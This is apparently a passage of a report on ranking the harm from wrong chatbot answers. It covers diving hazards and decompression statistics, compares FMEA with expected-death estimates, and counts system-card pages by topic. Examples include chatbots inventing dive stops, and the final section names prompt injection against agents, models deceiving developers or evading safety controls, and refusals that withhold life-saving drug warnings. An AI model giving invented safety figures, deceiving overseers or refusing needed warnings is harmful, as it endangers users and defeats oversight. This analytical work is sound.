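Nitrogen from the breathing gas dissolves in the body under pressure. On a slow ascent it leaves through the lungs, but on a fast one it can form bubbles, as in a newly opened bottle of fizzy water. The bubbles cause decompression sickness, which ranges from joint pain to paralysis. Symptoms often begin within an hour of surfacing, usually within six hours, and nearly always within 24. Doctors treat it with oxygen and time in a pressure chamber. Early treatment works best, but later treatment often helps too.

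A diver who holds their breath on the way up is in danger sooner. Air in the lungs doubles in volume between 10 m and the surface, which can tear the lungs and force bubbles into the arteries. The diver may lose consciousness within minutes of surfacing.

Prompt help can still fail when a diver collapses quickly. In the coroner's report *Dominic Hurley*, Schofield describes a 57-year-old man who fell ill near the end of a dive in July 2024 and made a rapid, uncontrolled ascent. He reached the boat but soon lost consciousness, and he died despite CPR and an air ambulance.

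Slower symptoms leave time to ask a chatbot, but they are hard to interpret. *Recreational and technical rebreather fatalities and diving safety status* (Tillmans, Saraiva and colleagues, 2026) lists the likely diagnoses in 47 emergency calls to the Divers Alert Network (DAN), a diving-safety organisation, about users of rebreathers, which recycle the diver's breath. Decompression sickness accounted for 22 of the calls, nine of them with effects on the nervous system. Anxiety, mostly about having decompression sickness, accounted for another eight. If a chatbot told all these divers to relax, some who had decompression sickness could suffer lasting injuries.

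Flying lowers the pressure again. The pressure in an airliner's cabin can drop to about three-quarters of surface pressure, so nitrogen still in the body can form bubbles even after a careful ascent. Widely used guidelines recommend waiting at least 12 hours before flying after a single dive that needed no stops on the way up, at least 18 hours after several dives, and longer after a dive with stops.

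A tourist who surfaces at 4pm and flies at 8am the next day has a gap of 16 hours, which is long enough after one simple dive but too short after a week of diving. A chatbot that says "yes, 16 hours is fine" without asking about earlier dives makes the same kind of mistake as one that assumes the weaker syrup.

### Good counts of deaths, poor counts of dives

Tillmans and colleagues put scuba deaths at about 180 to 220 a year in DAN's data, and consider that an undercount. For 2016, DAN had learned of 169 deaths, 72 of them in North America. DAN's full annual reports are slow to appear. *DAN Annual Diving Report 2020 Edition* (Tillmans, 2020) covers accidents from 2018, and Alert Diver's *DAN Dispatch* (2022) was still announcing it as new in the last quarter of 2022.

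The British Sub-Aqua Club (BSAC), the governing body for diving in the UK, publishes faster. Its *Annual Diving Incident Report 2024* (2025) records 239 UK incidents, including 12 deaths and 37 cases of decompression illness. Divernet's *Diving deaths up, says BSAC* (2024) lists 16 UK deaths in 2021, six in 2022 and nine in 2023. With so few deaths, a single year's total is weak evidence of whether diving has become safer. BSAC's *Learning from every dive* announced a webinar on the 2025 incidents for 2 November 2026.

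To calculate a death rate, researchers need the number of dives, which they have to estimate indirectly. Lippmann (2026), in *Scuba tank fill survey in Victoria, Australia*, asked suppliers how many tanks they had filled over 12 months and treated each fill as one dive. The result was about 50,000 dives, with two deaths and eight divers treated for decompression illness. Alert Diver's *Understanding DAN's accident data* gives an older rate from surveys of DAN and BSAC members.

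| Group | Deaths per 100,000 dives |
|---|---|
| DAN and BSAC members, 2010 | 0.5 |
| Scuba divers in Victoria, 2024–25 | 4 |
| Rebreather divers, 2013–2022 | 1.8 to 3.8 |

The eightfold gap between the first two rows may be mostly chance, since two deaths in 50,000 dives are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5 to 14 per 100,000 dives. The rebreather figure depends on a rough guess of 20,000 active divers.

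These rates don't measure how deadly a mistake is, because they cover all dives, and most dives go to plan. As with generators, nobody counts the people who made the mistake and were unharmed. Dividing BSAC's 12 deaths by its 37 decompression cases wouldn't measure this either, because BSAC puts each incident in only one category. A diver who died of decompression illness would normally be counted among the deaths, not the 37.

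The causes of death are more useful for choosing questions to test. Scuba Diving Industry Magazine (2026) cites research from 2008 in which running out of gas set off 41% of the fatal accidents studied. Tillmans and colleagues confirmed 241 rebreather deaths but could identify the disabling injury in only 117. The most common were heart trouble, with 29 deaths, and too little oxygen, with 21. Too much oxygen also contributed, but a rebreather adjusts its oxygen during the dive, so those deaths don't show how often people on ordinary nitrox go too deep. Medical examiners also tend to record diving deaths as drownings, which can hide a convulsion.

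These records suggest that a wrong answer to "Am I fit to dive?" may be deadlier than a wrong answer to "How deep can I go?" The average age of people who died diving in the UK in 2024 was 57. A man in his late fifties who gets chest pain climbing stairs could come to more harm from false reassurance about his heart than from a wrong depth limit. Fitness to dive probably deserves its own entry on the list.

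In immersion pulmonary oedema, fluid collects in the lungs while a person is in the water. BSAC says affected divers may believe their breathing equipment is faulty, or that they have run out of gas when there is plenty left. Even mild symptoms make another episode much more likely on the next dive, so BSAC tells people to stay out of the water until they have seen a doctor. A diver who asks a chatbot why the mouthpiece felt stiff, and gets advice on servicing it, could dive again the next day while still ill.

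### Warnings and forum trials

The evidence on AI diving advice consists of warnings and informal trials, with no systematic test of dive planning or diving medicine. That is enough to suggest what kinds of mistake to look for, but not to estimate an error rate.

Alert Diver's *Can AI make you a better diver, or put you at risk?* is a warning by Dubravka Vejnović, a technical diver and DAN Europe ambassador. Vejnović lists false claims seen on social media since chatbots became popular, including that drinking enough water prevents decompression sickness and that body fat is an advantage underwater. The most dangerous is probably the claim that rebreathers remove the risk of decompression sickness because they control oxygen. Rebreathers don't control how much nitrogen or other inert gas the body has absorbed, so the diver may still need to stop on the way up.

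Vejnović doesn't show whether a chatbot produced each claim, or which one, and people were spreading diving myths long before 2022. The article's argument that language models are unsuited to precise calculation is also out of date. Current models handle much harder mathematics than the depth formula, and would probably get 33.75 m right almost every time if the user gave the mix and the limit. An error is more likely when the user leaves out a fact, such as by asking how deep they can go "on nitrox" without naming the mix.

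Members of the diving forum ScubaBoard tried chatbots in the 2024 thread *Don't use AI (like ChatGPT) for planning a dive*. Some ran an AI-written plan for a dive with decompression stops through proper planning software and found that the plan was no good. It had the right general shape and vocabulary, but the stops were invented. The only warning in the first reply was a note that the plan was just an example. When a member questioned Claude further, it indicated that it wouldn't dive the plan.

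Another member asked Gemini how long a diver can stay at 30 m without needing decompression stops. Many tables allow about 20 minutes. Gemini answered that such limits typically aren't given below 21 m, and recommended training and a dive computer. That answer is wrong, but a diver who followed it would be safer.

A third reply gave a wrong formula for oxygen toxicity units, which track the slow damage oxygen does to the lungs. For an hour at 1.4 bar, a standard formula gives about 98 units and the chatbot's gives 1.8. Few readers would know which was right. This damage matters little on an ordinary holiday dive.

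The thread is weak evidence about current systems. The models are more than two years old, each member asked whatever came to mind, and people are more likely to post a ridiculous answer than a correct one. A proper test could compare answers with the calculated depth for hundreds of gas mixes and units, check ascent plans with planning software and, as with doses, include questions that leave out a necessary fact.

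### What stands between the answer and the water

Several checks that don't depend on the chatbot can catch a wrong depth limit. Dive shops normally ask for a nitrox certificate before they supply the gas, and the certificate course teaches the depth formula. Divers measure the oxygen in the cylinder and label the cylinder with its maximum depth. A dive computer with the right settings sounds an alarm at that depth, and a partner or guide may refuse to go deeper.

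In a made-up example, the shop and the course stop 80% of the people who believe the wrong answer, the computer stops 70% of the rest, and the partner stops half of those who remain. Only 3% of the people who believe this deadly answer (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5) then dive below the limit.

The multiplication works only if the checks fail for unrelated reasons. A diver who has forgotten the nitrox course may also forget to set the dive computer for the mix. A computer still set to air would show an oxygen pressure of 1.13 bar at 43.75 m, when the true figure was 1.72 bar, and its alarm would not sound until almost 57 m. Two partners who planned the dive from the same chatbot answer would both think 43 m was fine.

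Training seems to reduce accidents. Reports of decompression illness and rapid ascents in the UK have fallen for years, and BSAC thinks better teaching of buoyancy and planning may be the reason. BSAC trains divers, so it has an interest in that explanation. It also warns that qualifications don't make anyone immune to accidents, because its more advanced divers appear in the incident records more often than their numbers would suggest, though this may be because they dive more.

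A partner can also help after something has gone wrong. Divernet reports that sharing an alternative air source got the casualty to the surface in 83% of cases, and that a controlled lift by another diver did so in every case. But only one in three resuscitations after such a lift succeeded.

Half of the UK diving deaths in 2024 involved people who were diving alone or had become separated from their partner. That fits the idea that partners save lives, though nobody knows what share of all dives people make alone.

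### People without those checks

BSAC describes small battery-powered compressors that float on the surface and pump air down a hose 9 to 12 metres long. Anyone can buy one online without a certificate. In 2024 a person using such equipment died while diving alone, with no sign of formal training. Few details are available, and nothing suggests that a chatbot was involved. But a buyer may well ask a chatbot whether it's safe to use one without a course, and no shop assistant or instructor will hear the answer. If the reply leaves out the rule against holding your breath on the way up, the diver could die coming up from a depth of a few metres.

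Freedivers, who hold their breath instead of carrying gas, often have no operator or computer either. A common mistake is to take many fast, deep breaths before a dive to stay down longer. This adds little oxygen but removes carbon dioxide, the gas that creates the urge to breathe, so the diver feels comfortable while oxygen runs low.

The ascent then lowers the partial pressure of oxygen in the lungs. If the air in the lungs is down to 6% oxygen at 20 m, where the pressure is 3 bar, the partial pressure of oxygen is 0.18 bar, not far below that of normal air at the surface. At the surface, the same air would provide only 0.06 bar, too little to stay conscious. A freediver can therefore feel well at the bottom and black out just before surfacing. Anyone swimming alone will probably drown, so a user who takes the deep breaths on a chatbot's advice may die before anyone can correct it.

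The day before flying home, tourists had a dive shop, a guide and a partner they could ask, but they may have none of them by the time they pack. Airlines don't routinely ask whether passengers have been diving. A dive computer usually displays a no-fly time, but a tourist who hired one has already returned it. If symptoms begin in the air, the crew may have oxygen but won't have a pressure chamber. But decompression sickness seldom kills, and a traveller who asks before the final dive can skip it.

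### The scores

As before, these scores are for a wrong answer with no warning, but timing covers only the people the mistake injures. The last column estimates how many wrong answers another check would stop after the reader had believed them. It is separate from detectability because a dive computer can save a diver who never noticed the mistake.

| Wrong answer | Share who die | Share who notice before acting | Share who miss early treatment | Share that other checks stop |
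|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth limit too deep for the gas | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 95% | 90% |
| Advice to come up too fast | 1 in 1,000 | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Flying too soon | 1 in 100,000 | 15% | 30% | 20% |
| Fast, deep breaths before a freedive | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 90% | 20% |
| **All four together** | **1 in 1,000** | **15%** | **65%** | **50%** |

For the four kinds of answer together, the plausible ranges are 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 for deadliness, 5% to 40% for noticing, 30% to 95% for timing and 20% to 90% for other checks. The overall scores assume that people act on each kind about equally often. If most of these people are tourists asking about flights, the topic is much less deadly than the last row suggests.

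All these figures are judgements. The timing scores have the best support, because a convulsion underwater and an aching elbow in a hotel leave a diver very different amounts of time to respond. The deadliness scores could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The 90% for depth limits applies to certified divers who get their gas from a shop. It could be close to zero for someone who dives alone with a borrowed cylinder.

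## Combining the scores into a ranking

None of the three topics, mushrooms, doses and diving, scores worst on every measure. Eating a deadly mushroom on a chatbot's advice is about a hundred times as likely to kill as taking a typical wrong dose, but people presumably ask about doses far more often. Diving errors are the hardest to notice, but a dive computer or a partner stops many of them. A developer who can fix only one topic this month has to combine these scores into a single ranking.

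### Three scores multiplied together

Engineers have a standard method for such problems, **failure mode and effects analysis** (FMEA), which lists the ways a system can fail and scores each for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, traces it to a 1949 US military standard. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s. Hospitals adopted it in the early 1990s, according to Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*.

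A team of people with different jobs picks a risky process, draws it as a flowchart and lists what could go wrong at each step. The team then scores each failure on three scales, usually from 1 to 10. A high detection score means that the failure is hard to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get the **risk priority number**, which runs from 1 to 1,000, and works on the failures with the highest numbers first.

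Some organisations use shorter scales. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, a study of a teaching hospital in Sri Lanka, reproduces one from ISMP Canada, a medication-safety organisation.

| Score | Severity | Frequency | Would someone detect it before it reaches the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No effect | Yearly | Always |
| 2 | Slight trouble, no injury | Monthly | Likely |
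| 3 | May need hospital care | Weekly | Unlikely |
| 4 | Permanent harm | Daily | Never |
| 5 | Death or major permanent loss of function | Hourly | (no such score) |

An error that kills the patient, happens once a year and always escapes detection scores 5 × 1 × 4 = 20. An error that causes slight trouble, happens every hour and is likely to be caught by staff also scores 20 (2 × 5 × 2).

The method remains popular for new technology. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) proposed using radiotherapy's version for AI tools in clinics. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* still multiplies three scores, each from 1 to 10.

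### What goes wrong in the multiplication

The scores are ranks, so they show which of two failures is worse but not by how much. On the Canadian scale, an hourly error scores five times as high as a yearly one, although it happens 8,760 times as often. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, compares multiplying ranks to dividing one Fahrenheit temperature by another, which produces a meaningless number.

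Three ten-point scales allow 1,000 combinations, but these give only 120 different products. The three highest are 1,000, 900 and 810. Shebl and colleagues note that 88% of the range is empty and that some products, such as 60, 72 and 120, each come from 24 different combinations.

Many of those ties are between failures that nobody would treat alike. Suppose a wrong answer about generators scores 9 for severity, 2 for frequency and 5 for detection, and a bad recipe that upsets the stomach scores 3, 5 and 6. Both products are 90, though only the first error kills people. Wheeler found a similar pair using the car industry's manual. A hazardous fault in one car in three, which engineers had a moderately high chance of catching at the design stage, scored 360. An equally common flaw in the car's finish, which they couldn't catch, also scored 360.

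Small disagreements between scorers also have uneven effects. If frequency and detection both score 8, raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 points. If frequency scores 3 and detection scores 8, raising severity from 8 to 9 adds only 24, even though that step may be the difference between injury and death.

Better arithmetic doesn't help if the team has overlooked a failure. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams analyse the use of two antibiotics, then compared the results with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most common type. The teams also expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. There were only 22 incidents, and staff surely don't report everything, so the teams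 may have been more accurate about frequency than this comparison suggests. The missed doses are still a useful warning for anyone listing chatbot errors, because most of the severe errors in the NOHARM tests were also omissions.

### Putting severity first

Wheeler suggests scoring each scale from 1 to 5 and writing the digits side by side instead of multiplying them. A failure with severity 5, frequency 1 and detection 3 becomes 513, and the team sorts the codes from highest to lowest. Frequency matters only when two failures are equally severe, and detection only when they are also equally frequent. A reader who used longer scales replied to Wheeler's column, asking whether 811 is really a higher risk than 799. The objection is fair, because a failure that is rare and easy to spot would outrank one that is almost as severe, happens constantly and is nearly invisible.

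*A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) describes another method, which ranks failures from their verbal ratings without converting the ratings to numbers.

Car manufacturers' older rules partly addressed this problem by requiring attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number (Quality Digest, 2020). In 2019 the American and German industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the number with tables of "action priority" (AIAG, 2019; VDA QMC, *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, 2023).

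The team now looks up its three scores in a table that gives a priority of high, medium or low. For a high priority, the team must make an improvement or justify in writing why it is doing nothing. For a medium one it should do either, and for a low one it doesn't have to do anything. Barsalou compares a failure scoring 10, 6 and 2 with one scoring 2, 6 and 10. Both have a risk priority number of 120, but the first, which threatens life, gets a high priority and the second gets a low one. Barsalou also simulated 10,000 sets of scores and found that companies that had acted on every risk priority number of 100 or more would have about as much work if they acted on high and medium priorities, and less if they acted only on high ones.

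These remedies work well for a car, where most faults are annoying and a few are lethal. They help much less with a list of deadly wrong answers, where every topic gets the top severity score because a wrong answer could kill. The order then depends mainly on frequency. Detection comes last, although it is the score that distinguishes a confident error from an obvious one.

### How car engineers score the driver

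ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in cars, gives more weight to the person who could prevent the accident. Engineers rate severity from S0 to S3, and exposure, the chance of being in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, from E0 to E4. They rate **controllability**, the ability of the people involved to react in time to avoid the harm, from C0 to C3. In class C2, at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm, according to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*. A table converts the three ratings into a required level of safety work, from D, the strictest, down to A and then to ordinary quality management. NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, applied the standard to systems that keep a car in its lane.

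When the lane system steers too little and the car drifts out of its lane, NHTSA rates the hazard B if the driver is paying attention and D, a more serious rating, if not, even though the fault and the level of automation are the same. Likewise, a wrong dose from an AI is less dangerous when the user is a nurse, who may recognise the error, than when the user is a parent.

Apart from the zero classes, the ratings in NHTSA's report table depend only on the sum of the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A and anything lower gives ordinary quality management. Adding ranks is normally as dubious as multiplying them, but it is easier to defend here because each step in exposure or controllability is very roughly tenfold, so adding those two class numbers is roughly like multiplying the underlying quantities.

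The classes are still too coarse for AI answers. Class C3 covers every fault that fewer than 90% of people can avoid. According to the scores for mushrooms, doses and diving, at most about 40% of readers would notice any given error, so every topic would be C3 if classed only by how many readers notice.

### Counting expected deaths

The alternative is to estimate real quantities and multiply those:

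expected deaths = questions asked × P(wrong) × P(no effective warning) × P(acted on) × P(not caught in time) × P(death)

Each P is a probability among the cases left over from the previous step. For the generator in the garage, P(acted on) is the share of people who start the engine after reading a wrong answer that no warning has corrected. The result is a number of deaths, so a topic with twice the result is twice as bad. A topic that can't kill gets zero, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1.

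In the formula, "wrong" has to mean the same error that P(death) describes. Quesma's models identified 17% of death cap photos as edible species, but most mushrooms that people photograph aren't death caps. If one in 100 mushrooms people ask about contains amatoxins, and a chatbot identifies one in ten of those as edible, it makes the dangerous error in one of every 1,000 questions.

As with the mushroom scores, the formula must not count the same delay twice. If P(death) comes from hospital records, it already reflects any delay before treatment. P(not caught in time) should then treat an error as caught only if something prevents the injury, such as a dive computer's alarm, and the formula should omit the timing score.

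The formula also counts deaths that follow a wrong answer but weren't caused by it. Someone determined to eat the mushroom might have eaten it anyway. To count only the extra deaths, a developer would have to subtract those that would have happened with no answer or a correct one.

### Four topics under both methods

The next table applies the formula to one imaginary chatbot with about a billion users. The control topic is film casts, where errors are common and harmless. **Every number in the table is assumed.** The death rates and their ranges are the scores for each topic, and "acted on" combines the detectability score with a guess about how many people who believe a wrong answer would act on it. For example, 80% of people might believe a wrong answer about a mushroom, and perhaps a quarter of those would eat the mushroom, so "acted on" would be 20%. The brackets give plausible ranges.

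| Assumed input | Mushrooms | Doses | Diving | Film casts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions a year | 1 million (100,000 to 10 million) | 100 million (10 million to 1 billion) | 1 million (100,000 to 10 million) | 1 billion |
| Wrong in a dangerous way (for films, simply wrong) | 1 in 1,000 (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100) | 1 in 1,000 (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100) | 1 in 100 (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10) | 1 in 20 |
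| No effective warning | 5% (1% to 25%) | 20% (5% to 80%) | 20% (5% to 80%) | 100% |
| Acted on | 20% (7% to 60%) | 60% (40% to 80%) | 40% (20% to 80%) | 50% |
| Not caught in time | 90% (80% to 100%) | 90% (70% to 100%) | 50% (10% to 80%) | 100% |
| Death | 1 in 10 (1 in 30 to 1 in 4) | 1 in 1,000 (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100) | 1 in 1,000 (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100) | 0 |

Mushrooms have the lowest figure for warnings because nearly all the wrong answers in Quesma's free-answer test included a warning. Some people ignore warnings, as the Doubao user seems to have done, so the figure isn't even lower.

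Multiplying the central values gives these results.

| Topic | Deaths per wrong answer with no effective warning | Deaths per wrong answer of any kind | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 1 in 56 | 1 in 1,100 | 0.9 |
| Doses | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 9,300 | 11 |
| Diving | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 0.4 |
| Film casts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mushrooms are the most dangerous topic per wrong answer, eight times as dangerous as doses, but wrong answers about doses kill twelve times as many people in total because far more people ask about them. In this example, about 12,000 people a year act on a wrong dose. American poison centres alone record about 30 times as many medicine errors, so the figure is not absurdly high.

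The best ranking depends on what a developer plans to do. Total deaths are the better guide to where a more accurate model would save the most lives. An intrusive warning annoys everyone who asks, so the relevant measure for deciding where to add one is deaths per million answers, counting both right and wrong answers. This is 0.9 for mushrooms, 0.4 for diving and 0.1 for doses. Diving moves above doses on this measure because its assumed error rate is ten times as high.

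To run FMEA on the same assumptions, we set the frequency score to the exponent of the power of ten nearest to the number of wrong answers a year, so 1,000 scores 3. The detection score is 1 for every 10% of wrong answers that neither the reader nor any later check would catch. We assume that 90% of errors about film casts go uncaught.

| Topic | Severity | Frequency | Detection | Risk priority number |
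|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses | 10 | 5 | 7 | 350 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 3 | 7 | 210 |
| Diving | 10 | 4 | 4 | 160 |
| Film casts | 1 | 8 | 9 | 72 |

FMEA puts the topics in the right order by total deaths, but its scores badly misrepresent the differences between them. Doses score less than twice as much as mushrooms, although the expected deaths differ twelvefold. Film casts get nearly half the score of diving, although wrong answers about them kill no one. A deadly topic with only ten wrong answers a year and the same detection score as mushrooms would score 10 × 1 × 7 = 70 and rank below film casts.

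The order is also sensitive to how frequency is scored. If another team scored it by the error rate instead of the number of errors, giving 3 for one in 1,000 and 5 for one in 100, mushrooms and doses would tie at 210 and diving would score 200.

Sorting by severity first would put film casts at the bottom, but it would also put mushrooms below diving, because diving errors are more frequent. The car industry's action-priority table would rate all three deadly topics high, so it works well for removing film casts from the list, but the developer can't use it to decide where to start.

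### Which positions are firm

Multiplying all the lowest values in a column, or all the highest, would exaggerate the uncertainty, because six guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. A common shortcut measures how far each range extends from its central value in powers of ten, then combines those distances:

total distance = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆²)

For mushrooms, the six upward distances are 1, 1, 0.7, 0.48, 0.05 and 0.4, which combine to 1.7. Deaths a year could therefore be about 50 times the central estimate, and the downward range is similar. The full ranges are 0.02 to 45 deaths a year for mushrooms, 0.2 to 700 for doses and 0.001 to 30 for diving.

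The ranges overlap heavily, but some parts of the order are more reliable than others. If each range covers about 90% of the possibilities and the errors are independent, these are the rough chances that each comparison is correct.

| Comparison | Per wrong answer with no effective warning | Per wrong answer of any kind | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms worse than doses | 98% | 84% | 24% |
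| Mushrooms worse than diving | over 99% | 92% | 59% |
| Doses worse than diving | 68% | 66% | 82% |

Mushrooms rank firmly first when there is no warning. Doses probably rank first by total deaths, with about a three in four chance of ranking above mushrooms. Mushrooms are about as likely to rank above diving as below it by total deaths. Film casts rank last on every measure.

Much of the uncertainty about total deaths comes from the number of questions and the error rate. A developer could count the questions from its own records and measure the error rate with a few thousand test questions. If both matched the central guesses, the chance that wrong answers about doses kill more people than wrong answers about mushrooms would rise from 76% to 88%. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how many people heed a warning and how deadly a wrong dose is, which are harder to measure.

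### Scoring systems built for AI answers

The closest thing to FMEA for chatbot errors is *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026), from Geneva's university hospitals. It adapts a variant called FMECA, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes as FMEA with an added ranking of failures by how critical they are. A panel of eight experts listed 14 ways an AI-written summary of a hospital stay can fail and drew up five-point scales for occurrence, severity and detectability. Reviewers then independently marked 36 summaries that an open AI model had written from four patients' records.

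Agreement between the reviewers improved from the first round to the second, reaching "moderate-to-substantial" for identifying the type of failure and "good" for scoring severity and detectability. This is encouraging, because scores can't support a ranking if they depend on who gives them. But reviewers can agree and still be wrong, and the study covered only four patients. The summaries are also for hospital use, so these reviewers' detectability scores are weak evidence of whether a parent at home would notice a wrong dose.

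Grading errors by harm can change how error types compare, even without a full ranking. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 450 AI-written notes of medical consultations. The doctors found 191 sentences with invented or distorted content and 1,712 omissions, about nine times as many. If nobody corrected them, 84 of those sentences and 286 of the omissions could have changed the diagnosis or treatment. Among these more harmful errors, omissions were still more common, but only about three and a half times as common.

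Doctors are expensive, so Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tried to score risk automatically from the wording of an answer. The score looks for phrases in six groups: instructions about treatment, statements that someone should not take or do something, doses, advice on urgency, names of high-risk medicines, and overconfident claims. Each phrase has a weight chosen by hand. The program adds the weights and adjusts for length:

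score = (sum of the weights of the phrases present) ÷ (1 + log(1 + length in tokens))

The score ignores whether the answer is correct, as Doshi acknowledges. "Stop taking the tablets and go to hospital now" contains a treatment instruction and an urgent one, so it would score high even when it is right. "That should pass by the morning" might contain no listed phrase, but it could kill someone with a failing liver. A developer who trained a model to lower this score could make it stop giving advice that saves lives.

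The experiments were also small. Doshi put 200 invented patient questions to three sizes of FLAN-T5, an old and weak model by current standards, and then to the small model Phi-3. None of the FLAN-T5 models gave an explicit dose in any answer, so the main results provide no evidence about dose errors. The score might still be useful for picking out answers that give instructions, which a doctor could then check. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a system meant to check the content itself, for example by verifying that a guideline cited for a medicine applies to the patient.

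Other tools use scales much like those of FMEA. *CareGuardAI* (2026) has one AI model rate each answer to a patient on a five-level scale, from minimal risk to life-threatening, and separately score it for invented or illogical content. *CART* (2026), a system for automated red-teaming, adds up weighted scores for severity, how widely the damage spreads, how reliably the failure recurs and how confident the AI judge is. Because the scores are added, the others can outweigh severity. With equal weights, a trivial fault that scores 1 for severity and 5 for everything else averages 4. A lethal fault that affects one person and rarely recurs could score 5 for severity and confidence but 1 for spread and recurrence, which averages 3. *CART* also doesn't score whether the user would notice the fault.

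All these systems give an answer the same score whoever reads it. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much the reader matters. They collected advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had professionals invent users with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on things like chronic illness, debt and isolation. An AI judge rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, with and without seeing the user's profile. The answers averaged about 5 ("safe") without a profile, but dropped to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge saw that the user was highly vulnerable.

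The researchers then added up to five personal details to the question, as a real user might, and had the models answer again. This didn't fully close the gap, even when professionals had chosen the details that mattered most for safety. The size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers didn't check the AI judge against human ratings on a large scale, and telling a judge that a user is vulnerable may itself lower the score. A drop is plausible, since older people in hospital after a medicine error are much more likely to die than children are.

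Ranking a topic requires calculating expected deaths separately for each risk group and adding the results. Suppose that 90% of the people who follow a wrong answer have a one in 10,000 chance of dying and the other 10% have a one in 100 chance. The average risk is about one in 900, but 92% of the expected deaths are in the smaller group. A tester who posed only as a healthy adult would estimate the risk at one in 10,000 and rank the topic far too low.

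## Whether red-teaming budgets follow the ranking

If the assumed figures in the ranking are roughly right, a developer who wants to save the most lives should test questions about medicine doses first. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any developer does. Companies usually release a new model with a system card, a long document about how they tested the model and what they found. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 fills five pages, but none of its headings concerns the hours or money spent on each topic. Outsiders have to judge effort from indirect signs such as dates and page counts, all of which can mislead.

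Some outside testers report how long their work took. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October, looked for ways to misuse it in biology, and delivered its final report 18 days later. METR (2026), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to judge whether the model could greatly speed up AI research. Neither test concerned advice to ordinary users. The length of a test also doesn't show how many people worked on it, and METR worked under an unpaid agreement, so its testing would not have appeared in a budget.

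Time limits vary widely even among published red-teaming exercises. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found limits from thirty minutes to two weeks.

### Counting pages in two developers' cards

A rougher stand-in is the number of pages a system card gives each risk. The table sorts the risks into three groups. "Misuse" includes hijacking an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) by hiding instructions in something it reads. "Misbehaviour" is harm the model does on its own initiative, such as deceiving its developers or getting around a safety control. The OpenAI figures come from the contents list of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

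| What the pages test | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (195 pages) | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (first 70 pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 50 | 10 |
| The model's own misbehaviour | 60 | 51 |
| Wrong answers to users in good faith | at most 3 | at most 3 |

Anthropic's 50 pages on misuse include 16 on chemical and biological weapons and 14 on hacking. Its three pages on wrong answers cover two health tests and one test of factual errors. Another four pages cover tests of how the model treats people at risk of suicide or with eating disorders. Those users also ask in good faith, but the danger there is mostly a harmful response to distress, not a wrong fact. Including them would raise the total to seven pages, about 4% of the card, compared with 27 pages on the model's own welfare.

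OpenAI's figure for misuse is too low because the chapter on dangerous capabilities only starts on page 71. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) moves the assessment of these capabilities near the front and covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself.

None of the 14 headline points in the Astra and GPT-6.2 cards is about wrong advice. OpenAI opens the Astra card with the seven most important things to know about the launch's safety. They cover hacking, resistance to trick prompts, the model's alignment with its developers' intentions, monitoring for misbehaviour, how hard the model is to monitor, its conduct while browsing and doing office work, and its handling of high-risk requests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the GPT-6.2 card's seven points one by one.

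Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, covers mostly the same topics as the card from three weeks earlier. Its summary includes one result somewhat relevant to doses: Opus 5.5 gave harmless replies to single harmful requests slightly less often than Claude Opus 5 did, mainly when the requests concerned illegal substances. Some of Sam Nelson's questions about combining drugs might have belonged in that test. But a refusal would normally count as harmless, even though someone about to combine two sedatives needs to hear that the mixture can stop their breathing.

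Page counts are weak evidence of effort, since a chart that took a team months may fill less space than a transcript pasted in within minutes. Two companies are also a small sample. Some of the work appears outside the system cards, which could move the balance either way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a separate document from August, has a chapter on misalignment that runs from page 17 to at least page 82, so the card understates the attention to misbehaviour. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* describes a global network of doctors who review OpenAI's model outputs, identify failures and write test criteria. That could be a great deal of work on wrong advice, but it takes up almost no room in a system card.

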